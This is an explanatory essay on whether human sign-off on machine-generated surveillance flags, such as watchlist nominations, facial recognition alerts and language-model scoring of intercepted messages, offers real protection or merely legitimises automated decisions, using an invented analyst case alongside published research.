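# Nominal human review and the legitimation of automated surveillance and repression

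## How a machine flag becomes an official decision

Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use software to pick out people who may be dangerous. The software produces a flag, which marks a person, message or record as suspicious. A flag can lead to an entry on a suspicion list, an official list of people whom the authorities may watch, stop, search, detain or refuse, whether or not they have been charged with a crime. An official or contractor usually confirms the flag before the entry is made. This step is the sign-off, and governments point to it when they say that a human makes the final decision. Rules often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

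The dispute is about what the human reviewer actually does. Critics argue that when the review is only a formality, it makes a machine's decision look like due process and moves the blame for mistakes onto junior staff. Following one flag from start to finish helps show whether they are right.

### From a text message to a border post

In an invented case, a man with permanent residence in the United States writes to his brother abroad about a football match, "On Saturday we bury them." An intelligence agency is intercepting the brother's messages. It uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text, which can translate, summarise and sort it) to score how threatening each message looks, and this one gets a high score.

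People have decided which channels to intercept, which examples to train the model on, and how high a score must be to trigger a flag, but no one has yet decided anything about this man in particular. The record so far consists of the message, the score and a time.

Parts of this first step already exist. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a language model on millions of Arabic conversations obtained through surveillance. In the United States, the telecom company Securus Technologies has built a model that screens prisoners' communications and, according to 10News, alerts human agents, who look more closely. The company's president describes it as a large language model in Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*,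 and the agents choose whether to act on its flags. In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked vendors about a system that would let investigators query wiretaps and billions of communications records in ordinary language. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* notes that this was market research and did not commit the agency to buying anything. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that using language models in foreign-intelligence work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

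The model also determines which messages no human will ever see. Suppose that on a hypothetical day it scans a million messages, ten of them from people planning violence. The agency sets the threshold so that the model flags 200, as many as one analyst can review in a shift. If the model is good and flags eight of the ten dangerous messages, the other 192 flags are wrong. The analyst can correct those errors by rejecting the flags, but she can't catch the two remaining dangerous messages, because they are among the 999,800 that nobody opens. In general, when real threats are rare, most flags from even a good model will be wrong, and a reviewer who sees only flagged messages can correct false alarms but not missed threats.

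With 200 flags in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has two minutes and twenty-four seconds for each. Her screen shows the sentence, a translation, the score and two buttons. She could open the brothers' earlier messages, in which they argue about a goalkeeper, with one click, but she presses "confirm" without reading them. The record holds her user name, a time and the word "confirmed". It would hold the same three things if she had spent the whole afternoon on the case, and an auditor could tell the difference only from the gap between one time stamp and the next.

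*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls a job like the analyst's "trivial monitoring". It models human oversight as a computation that pauses at certain points to ask a person a question. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead the machine to different results, and stopping the machine does not count as a result. In trivial monitoring none of the questions is real, so the person can let the process run or halt it but cannot add anything she knows to the output. In an "endpoint action" the machine does its part and then hands over one real choice. In an "involved interaction" the work passes back and forth many times, as it would if the analyst could ask for the week's messages, correct the translation and have the model score the exchange again. "Trivial" refers to the person's influence on the computation. The paper accepts that being able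 to halt a process is still a crucial safety role, and a halt is all that matters to a man about to be put on a suspicion list.

Her confirmation does not by itself put him on a suspicion list. The main American one is the terrorist watchlist, maintained by the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates a person, and the center makes the final decision to accept or reject the nomination. In between, analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center (for international cases) or the FBI (for domestic ones) vet every name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024). The Cipher Brief's *How the Terrorist Watchlist Works* counts three to four reviews before an entry goes live. The usual standard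 is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, which requires no charge or conviction. One subset of the list holds people who fall short of that standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist, so the man's brother could qualify once the man is listed.

How much three or four reviews add depends on what the later reviewers read. If the file contains only one message, one score and one confirmation, then four people have looked at a single piece of evidence, and each reviewer after the first has reason to assume that someone earlier looked more carefully.

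The record also splits at this point. GAO describes a classified repository at the National Counterterrorism Center that contains the derogatory information on people in international cases, meaning the reasons for suspecting them. The watchlist itself contains identifying details such as names, birth dates, fingerprints and photographs, so from here on the man's name is shared without the reason it was listed.

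The FBI would like to use more software at this stage too. In March 2026 it asked vendors about predictive models for the Threat Screening Center and about automating repetitive manual tasks that involve large volumes of data, according to procurement documents that Reason obtained for *Minority Report* (2026). This request for information is not evidence of a system in use, but it does show the direction the FBI is taking, as does CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* (2026). If the center automates part of the checking that follows a nomination, software could check a machine's flag before a second person does.

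Months later the man flies home from visiting his brother, and the border officer's screen shows a match. Screeners receive only unclassified identifying details, The Cipher Brief explains. The officer can use these to decide whether the traveller is the person in the entry, and whether to question him, search him or, because he is a permanent resident and not a citizen, perhaps refuse him entry. But he has no information for judging whether the suspicion is sound. He writes up the encounter, which creates another official record of the man as a suspect.

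According to GAO, the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, on the ground that disclosure could reveal sources and methods. An American citizen or permanent resident whom an airline turns away because of the No Fly List may learn of that status through a complaints procedure at the Department of Homeland Security. Between December 2021 and September 2023, the procedure received roughly 20,000 inquiries from citizens and permanent residents, of which 289 concerned the watchlist. The government changed nothing in 171 of these cases, removed the person from the list in 88, and moved the person to a less severe category in nine. The other 21 involved people who had never been on the list but resembled someone who was. A removal does not prove that the original entry was a mistake, since circumstances can change. Still, 88 removals out of 289 is a high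 enough share to make one wonder whether some people who never inquired would also have been removed if they had.

### Nominal and meaningful review

Whether the analyst's sign-off was worth anything depends on four conditions.

1. Time. Two minutes and twenty-four seconds may be enough for an obvious joke and is too little for slang in a second language.
2. Independent information. She needs something other than the machine's own output to check it against, and the argument about the goalkeeper would have done.
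3. Authority to reject. Her "no" has to end the matter, or at least stop it until someone answers her reasons.
4. Freedom from penalty for rejecting.

The last condition is that the analyst is likely to be blamed for only one kind of mistake, which is easy to overlook because no screen or manual shows it. If she dismisses a flag and the sender later attacks someone, her name is on the dismissal, but if she confirms a wrong flag, a stranger loses some hours at an airport and nobody questions her about it. Wanting to keep her job is enough reason for her to start confirming every flag.

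Review is meaningful when the reviewer can examine independent evidence and does reject wrong flags. It is nominal when she lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to do so, even if she has the other three. The policy scholar Ben Wagner uses the term quasi-automation for a process that is automated in substance but has a person approve each result.

Similar lists appear in the literature. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person may fairly bear responsibility for a final decision if she has "power, information, judgment, and time". Chiodo and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others: an overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Neither list explicitly mentions penalties. The closest items are lack of courage and inappropriate workplace requirements,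 which Chiodo and colleagues include among the ways review fails.

An analyst who meets all four conditions may still confirm every flag because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never consults easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The paper cites a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots followed the advice, while only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist.

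Automation bias also covers failures to act because no alert came, such as when an analyst happens on an alarming message and lets it go because the model did not flag it. It does not cover the 999,800 unread messages, because nobody had seen any evidence in them to ignore. Nor does it cover an analyst whose employer gives her no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues make this point about Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets, which analysts reportedly approved after a few seconds in some cases. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, automation bias is the wrong explanation and the deaths are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse. The distinction matters because attributing an error to bias blames the analyst, even if whoever set the workload made checking impossible.

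### What the person is there for

So far the analyst's job has been to catch mistakes, which is only one reason a government might put her there. Crootof and colleagues list nine and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind.

Correcting errors comes first on their list, and their example is MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations the system made on its own were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate. But a human step that halves the error rate spares many people a false accusation.

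A human reviewer can also serve purposes that have little to do with accuracy. One is dignity, on the view that it is degrading for a machine alone to judge someone. Another is to slow the process down. If every flag needs a signature, the agency cannot act on more flags than its staff can sign, unless it hires more staff or shortens the time for each flag. A third is accountability, so that somebody answers for the result. Holding the reviewer accountable is fair if she had real control, but if she had little, she becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's failure.

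Another role is the stand-in, whose presence suggests that someone has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not anyone has. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins, but they have not measured this. The remaining roles are giving reasons for decisions, serving as a backstop when the machine breaks down, linking the system to its users, and keeping a human in a job. One person can fill several roles at once. The football fan's analyst fails to correct errors but might still serve as a stand-in.

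### Legitimation and its audiences

Human reviewers who act as stand-ins or give reasons can help legitimise a practice, making it appear lawful and proper whether or not it is. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate even if her reasons are inaccurate. They also cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who argues that requirements for human oversight often legitimise faulty and controversial government algorithms without fixing their basic problems.

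A human signature may make a decision appear lawful to three audiences: courts and regulators, the public, and the officials themselves. The evidence about courts and regulators lies in statutes, judgments and what agencies must disclose. For the public, surveys and experiments can show whether people accept a decision more readily when a human has signed it. The officials get the least attention. The analyst can tell herself that she only passes on a lead, the screening center can rely on the analyst, and the border officer can rely on the center. Evidence about them has to come mostly from interviews, leaks and internal records, which are patchy. A signature might satisfy one audience but not another, so a survey of the public can't show how judges would respond.

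There are three competing views of how human review affects surveillance and repression. Critics of nominal review argue that a human signature makes what is in substance a machine's decision look like due process, which helps surveillance and repression grow. Defenders of human review argue that reviewers with enough time and real authority protect people from wrong flags, and that bad review should be improved. Sceptics of both views argue that repressive states do what they want with or without a signature, so the signature explains little of their conduct.

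They disagree on five questions. Do reviewers change outcomes, or do they approve such a high share of flags (the confirmation rate) that review hardly matters? Does human review make it easier to extend surveillance systems and lengthen lists, as the critics expect, or does it limit them because reviewers take time and must be paid? Can a court find out what the reviewer saw and how long she looked before signing? Does a human reviewer make the public more accepting of surveillance? That would matter a lot to the critics but hardly at all to a government that does not need the public's consent. And when a flag turns out to be wrong, is the analyst blamed, or the people who bought the system, set the threshold and gave her 200 flags a day?

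## The case that human sign-off lends legitimacy to machine decisions

Critics of nominal review claim that reviewers do a poor job, and also that a reviewer who never changes a decision can still affect whether a government gets to run the system at all. The strongest argument for the second claim has four steps.

1. People cannot reliably catch the errors of the systems they oversee.
2. Lawmakers and agencies assume that people can, and treat the presence of a reviewer as what makes a system acceptable.
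3. So the reviewer answers the objections to a system without removing their cause.
4. So governments adopt systems that they, their courts or their voters would otherwise have refused.

If this is right, a useless reviewer can be worse than none, because an agency that lets software put people on a suspicion list can point to her signature instead of defending the software.

### What 41 policies ask of the reviewer

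Green (2022) gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two kinds of American risk-assessment tool. He sorted them by their main requirement.

Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly serious. The word "solely" is the weak point, because a literal reading exempts any decision in which a person takes part, however little they do.

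Another fourteen stress discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the machine's advice. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's algorithm could have a high impact on people. Only seven documents, including Washington State's law on facial recognition, say that the human input must be "meaningful". Together, the seven suggest that a meaningful reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. None explains how to tell whether a particular review meets this standard.

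Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask. People who are free to overrule an algorithm often do it badly. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had advised releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm's result can lead them to trust wrong results more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green adds that the job itself is badly conceived, because agencies buy these systems on the ground that they predict better than people do, and then ask people to check the predictions.

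The second flaw follows from the first. If reviewers don't fix the problems, requiring review makes a faulty algorithm look safe and moves responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing. The court worried about errors in the scores and about due process, and it answered both worries by saying that judges keep their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to consult one that may only accompany a sentence they would have given anyway.

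Austria's public employment service is a plainer example. It uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive, and it praised the algorithm as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Having a human reviewer let the service promote the algorithm's results while distancing itself from them.

Green wants the burden of proof to fall on the agency before it starts using an algorithm, but he doesn't conclude that governments should remove the humans. In the first stage of his proposal, the agency writes a report that explains why the use is acceptable (he would ban police facial recognition outright), how far the decision depends on judging individual circumstances, and how well the algorithm performs in tests. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must run experiments to show that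 they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It must also plan to keep monitoring them afterwards. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and it may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

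The first stage would be easy to apply to the analyst who confirmed the football fan's message. Before deploying the model, her agency could give analysts a batch of flags already known to be right or wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected while working at their normal pace. The second stage is much harder to apply, because an intelligence agency will not publish a report on which messages it intercepts and how it scores them. The proposal therefore fits a city police department far better than the agencies that feed the watchlist.

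### From the cockpit to the watchlist

Green's point about responsibility draws on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which grew out of her earlier research on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation instead.

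Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot made the fatal mistake of pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. But the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, the controls didn't show either of them what the other was doing, and Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

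Elish traces this partly to aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad handover leads to a crash, an autopilot that gave the pilot that time has still met the standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

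A watchlist analyst is in a different position. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form just after a highly publicised accident, and a wrong flag rarely causes one. Usually nobody looks for a culprit, so neither the analyst nor anyone above her is blamed. That changes if she rejects a flag and an attack follows, or if a wrong flag becomes a scandal. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. Their chief later blamed a sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed. Green notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

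The analyst also gets no alarm like the one that alerts a pilot, because a wrong flag looks the same as a correct one. She is closer to the technicians in Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians did not become a crumple zone, because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An analyst who confirmed a wrong flag could be cleared in the same way, but only if somebody investigated.

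Elish examines how the press and the public, mainly in America, assign blame, and she leaves legal liability aside. She says an operator may end up taking the blame "accidentally or intentionally". Her cases show who is blamed after a failure, but they don't show that anyone hired the operator for that purpose.

### Rubber stamps and ornaments

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, is more suspicious of employers' motives. One of his examples of quasi-automation comes from border policing. Software combines airlines' passenger records with other data, such as social media information bought from private companies, and estimates how likely each traveller is to be a smuggler or a terrorist. Police officers choose the probability above which they will search someone. Officers may in theory ignore a result, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely. The searches also help the police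 calibrate the software, so even searching an innocent traveller is useful because it provides a negative result. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, but no comparable rules make the software's developers liable.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Wagner's view that officers follow every lead is based on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an estimate from Frontex, the European border agency, that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That estimate is for ordinary passport checks, and he infers that a guard would have little more time for a flag.

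Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Several match the conditions for meaningful review. Others concern whether the reviewer is qualified, gets support for stressful work, and must adapt to the system more than it adapts to her. In the most original, he argues that the more legal liability a reviewer carries for failures, the more likely her employer put her there to carry it.

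Quasi-automation matters legally because rules for fully automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may not apply once a person approves the result. Wagner wants to extend the rules to cover rubber-stamping. European data protection authorities had already stated in guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, so an agency that uses this loophole is relying on nobody checking what its reviewers do.

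Wagner expects a good reviewer to overrule the machine regularly. Green replies that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs regular overruling. This disagreement matters for surveillance because a competent analyst facing 192 wrong flags out of 200 would have to reject nearly every flag. Hardly any automated search for rare threats would meet Green's standard. Anyone who thinks some of these searches are justified has to side with Wagner and pay for reviewers who have time to reject wrong flags.

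*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person influences the decision in a particular case from whether she appears to. The phrase "human in the loop" conflates these two questions, whose answers can combine in four ways.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | Manifest humanity: a doctor uses imaging software to make a diagnosis | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk can only repeat the rule |
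| **No person appears to** | Faux automation: remote workers steer a "self-driving" delivery robot | Full automation: a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a feature kept as ornament after it has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The motor vehicle clerk in the table tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper. The driver sees a human face and assumes that a good argument might help, but the clerk can't make an exception. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think the clerk's presence misleads people about their chances of contesting a decision. It also makes it harder for the public to debate whether to automate such decisions, because they don't look automated. Companies and state agencies have an incentive to keep up the appearance of human involvement, since some people will resist a process without it.

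The paper doesn't condemn every appearance of this kind. A patient may prefer to hear a grave diagnosis from a person even if a machine made it. Courts protect appearances too, as when a judge must step aside because she might seem biased, whether or not she is.

The watchlist analyst doesn't fit neatly into the table. She can stop a flag, so she has more power than the clerk, even if she never uses it. The traveller never sees her, so she can't give him false hope. If her presence reassures anyone, it reassures the courts, legislators and journalists who ask the agency how its system works.

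### Humanwashing and the output that nobody can unsee

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) restates the criticism by comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, the use of environmental language to make a product look cleaner than it is. The paper traces the loop to remote-controlled machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. A person who supervises that circuit is literally in a loop, but there is usually no such circuit when software recommends a decision about someone. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, so the phrase can make an official who merely receives information sound as if she is in control.

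The paper also cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it otherwise. If that pattern holds for flags, reviewers will become less useful as models improve. But the comparison measures overall performance, and a reviewer who misses some real threats might still spare many innocent people.

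Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human reviewer has and whether any research shows it. If she has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human review to be probably humanwashing. They also admit that researchers still need to find out what reviewers do in practice. They propose surveying how often reviewers override AI systems and closely observing them at work. Until that research is done, reviewers will often have no evident effect simply because nobody has studied them.

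The Department of Homeland Security has argued that some of its AI tools escape stricter federal safeguards because a human reviews their output. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, an opinion piece, Froude (2026), a research analyst at Democracy Forward, calls independent review of this kind a myth because a person cannot unsee an output. By the time the reviewer reads it, the system has already determined what is included, what is left out and how it is presented. All of this shapes what she does next, even if she believes she is using her own judgment.

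It is hard to dispute that a machine's output influences the person reviewing it, but that doesn't prove much. A detective can't unhear an informer's tip, but he can still check it and find it false. The claim that people cannot reject a machine's output is wrong, since the judges in Green's survey regularly rejected risk scores. Froude argues by analogy with the way unverified misinformation can colour a person's memory, which is a poor guide to how a trained reviewer will act with other evidence and the power to say no.

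A partial remedy is to have reviewers write down a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's, which Green reports helps people use algorithms better. The analyst can't fully do this, because she only sees messages the model has flagged. But her agency could mix unflagged messages into her queue and hide the scores until she had made up her mind, so that she would have to read each message to judge it.

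### Testing the four steps

The critics' argument begins with an empirical claim, and much depends on the word "reliably", because a reviewer who catches only half of the wrong flags is unreliable but still useful. Green says that the vast majority of research supports the claim, but he also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He says that how far better design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. Most of his evidence comes from courts, laboratories and studies of automation in other fields. His facial recognition cases are the closest to an analyst reading intercepted messages.

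The second step, a claim about documents, is the best supported of the four. Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy. Still, "assume" is too strong for some of the documents. Seven of them demand meaningful input because their drafters knew that review can be empty.

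Whether the third step holds depends on what people object to. If they object that a system makes too many mistakes, a good reviewer removes part of the cause, and the step holds only as far as the first one does. If they object that the government should not be reading the messages at all, even the most careful reviewer cannot help. Green makes this second point himself, arguing that even ideal oversight would legitimise unjust systems because critics would find it harder to say that an agency should not use them.

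He may be right, but the point weakens the critics' case. If review legitimises a system either way, by hiding its errors when done badly and correcting them when done well, then showing that review is bad doesn't help us determine whether legitimation is taking place. The critics are left with an objection to the surveillance itself, which someone who believes in human review could share.

The fourth step is a causal claim, and it has the weakest evidence. To show that reviewers led a government to adopt a system, we have to know what it would have done without them. An agency might have bought the same software anyway and added the analyst later because the model made too many mistakes to run alone. Her review would be just as poor, but it would have played no part in the purchase. *Loomis* is better evidence because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the scores. But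 nobody knows whether the court would have banned COMPAS or attached some other condition if it had thought discretion worthless.

This gap is easy to miss because "legitimises" can describe either an intention or an effect. An agency might hire reviewers to win approval and fail, or hire them in good faith and win approval that the system doesn't deserve. "Humanwashing" suggests an intention, but the test that Wilson and colleagues propose looks only at whether the reviewer affects decisions, so an agency that sincerely believed in its reviewers could fail it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify an incentive, which is a reason to suspect an intention but doesn't prove one. Internal emails or procurement files could show why an agency wanted a reviewer. Evidence of the effect would have to be something like a legislature rejecting a system, then accepting it once the agency promised human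 review, with little else changed.

Green himself mentions cases that suggest otherwise. Several American jurisdictions have banned police facial recognition altogether, even though the police could have promised that an officer would check every match.

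## The case that human review protects people

People defend human review on different grounds. Police forces and intelligence agencies defend the review they already carry out. Reformers accept that much of it is poor, but believe it would protect people if agencies designed it properly. A third argument is that even a careless reviewer offers some protection, because a person takes time, can answer questions and may refuse. Proof that analysts confirm nearly every automated result would refute the agencies' defense but not the reformers'.

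### What agencies promise

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a suspicion list. In the 2026 statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner says that "technology never replaces professional judgement". He promises that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it and decide on the spot what to do, if anything. The force also searches for faces in CCTV and phone footage after an incident. For these searches, its website promises only that a human will always review a possible match and decide whether it is correct.

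An officer in the street can check an automated alert more easily than an analyst reading messages, because she can compare the person's face with the photograph and ask for a name. Figures from one police force suggest that this works. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that police arrested 962 people following live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the system wrongly flagged ten. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them.

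That is a good record, but officers had only ten errors to catch in a year, while the analyst with 200 flags has to reject 192 in a day. The force also compiles its own figures. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, and an officer who quickly releases an innocent person can't change how often the camera flags black people.

Like the officer at the border, the officer in the street checks whether someone is the person on the list, but not whether that person should be on it. Nobody reviews the decision to scan everyone else. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects mainly to this scanning, which covered more than three million people in a year and which it fears will make London feel like an open prison. Supporters cite the same number as evidence of accuracy, and both sides can be right, because a system can make few mistakes and still scan too many people.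 The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) records a motion citing 12 false alerts among three million faces in 2025.

Intelligence agencies make weaker promises about human review. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the agency's director says that "only people can decide which path to follow". This means that people will set the direction, which they could do without checking any particular output. He also says the agency has to move fast, and criticises a past culture that put process ahead of speed.

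His deputy, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency's planned AI "coworkers" "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). But he added that the software would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report. It is hard to see how it could do that without doing some of the thinking. Government Executive (2026) reports that humans would remain part of the process.

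In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal, Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI affects an analyst's reasoning before she reaches any conclusion, because it helps frame the problem and the options. Its fluent prose can also make a weak hypothesis sound authoritative. Pfaff warns that an analyst under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept the text uncritically. The article is a short argument by a researcher at the National Intelligence University and reports no experiment, but it describes conditions under which the official promise of human review is likely to fail.

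The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the American border and immigration agencies, has used human review as grounds for exempting some AI tools from stricter federal safeguards. The quality of that review therefore matters much more than it would if the promise of review were only public relations.

### Designing review that works

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to competent people. Developers must also enable these overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

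Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that making reviewers aware of automation bias will do much to prevent it. The bias has many causes, including the design of the software, the reviewer's motivation and how her employer organises the work. The Act makes the developer responsible for this awareness, but the developer has no say over how many flags an analyst gets in a shift. The duty is also hard to enforce, since proving that bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

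The first stronger measure would be to limit the invented analyst's workload. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can do 32 in an eight-hour shift, so 200 flags would need seven analysts. An agency that won't hire six more can raise the threshold until the model flags only 32 messages, but then it will probably miss more of the ten dangerous ones. Every form of review involves this choice, although giving one analyst all 200 flags hides it.

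Hiding the scores until she has judged each message and mixing unflagged messages into her queue are meant to make her think, but they would take time too. If the agency added 200 unflagged messages without adding analysts, she would have 72 seconds for each message, half of what she has now. Without a workload limit, these measures could leave her less time to think about each message.

Reviewers should have to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits. Under the plan, a human referee who agrees with the recommendation signs it and issues the decision. A referee who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state agency then investigates the discrepancy. Referees are free to disagree, but agreeing is much less work and doesn't prompt an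 investigation.

Requiring analysts to give a reason whether they confirm or dismiss a flag would remove part of this imbalance. The reason for confirming would have to cite something other than the machine's output, such as an earlier message. Otherwise, the analyst could just restate the score in words. Even with this rule, someone who writes 200 reasons a day will soon be pasting stock sentences. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who does not understand the basis for a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

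Test cases are harder to fake. Suppose the agency slips ten flags it knows are wrong into an analyst's queue. If she normally catches half of the wrong flags, she has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of confirming all ten, so a single day's test could expose a reviewer who confirms everything. The agency would also have to include some flags it knows are right, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The tests have to look like ordinary work, or she will be careful only when she spots one.

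Finally, somebody should audit the flags that analysts confirm. Pfaff recommends audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases in which AI contributed to a mistaken assessment. But a review that starts from a known mistake will rarely find a wrongly confirmed flag, because the man on the suspicion list may never learn why border officers keep questioning him. An auditor needs a random sample of confirmed flags and enough time to examine each one from scratch, without knowing what the analyst decided.

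These measures are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they would work for people who review surveillance flags. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves call for more empirical research. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have successfully treated the person and the machine as one system. These successes are encouraging, but surveillance may lack the pressure that improved railways. Train crashes are obvious to everyone and usually lead to an investigation, unlike wrong entries on a secret list.

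Critics also object that agencies won't pay for proper review. The Nevada plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who properly checked the transcript and the evidence would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An agency that buys software to replace seven analysts has little reason to rehire them as reviewers unless a law or a budget condition forces it to.

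### Keeping a reviewer who rarely says no

Some defences of human review don't depend on the reviewer catching errors. Crootof and colleagues note that privacy scholars have long traced some of the harms of surveillance to its efficiency. When watching people is slow and expensive, a government has to choose whom to watch. Requiring a signature brings back some of that delay and expense. At her usual pace, the analyst can sign 200 flags a day, so acting on 10,000 a day would take 50 analysts, even if they approved every flag.

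The protection disappears if the agency cuts the time for each flag. At ten seconds each, one analyst could sign 2,880 a day and four could handle all 10,000. A button that confirmed a whole page at once would remove the limit almost entirely. Review therefore slows the agency only if each decision takes a minimum time, which a rule requiring only a signature doesn't guarantee. Slow review can also hurt innocent people, who may wait longer to be taken off the list if removal needs a signature too.

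A signature also identifies an official whom a judge or an inspector can question. They can ask her what she read and how long she spent on it, and "I read one sentence and looked at the score" would be a damaging answer for her agency. This works only if someone knows that she exists and has the power to summon her. Crootof and colleagues also raise the possibility that a human is in the loop so that powerful people have someone to influence. A minister who wants a journalist on a suspicion list could have somebody change the model, but human review also lets him intimidate an analyst who is worried about her job.

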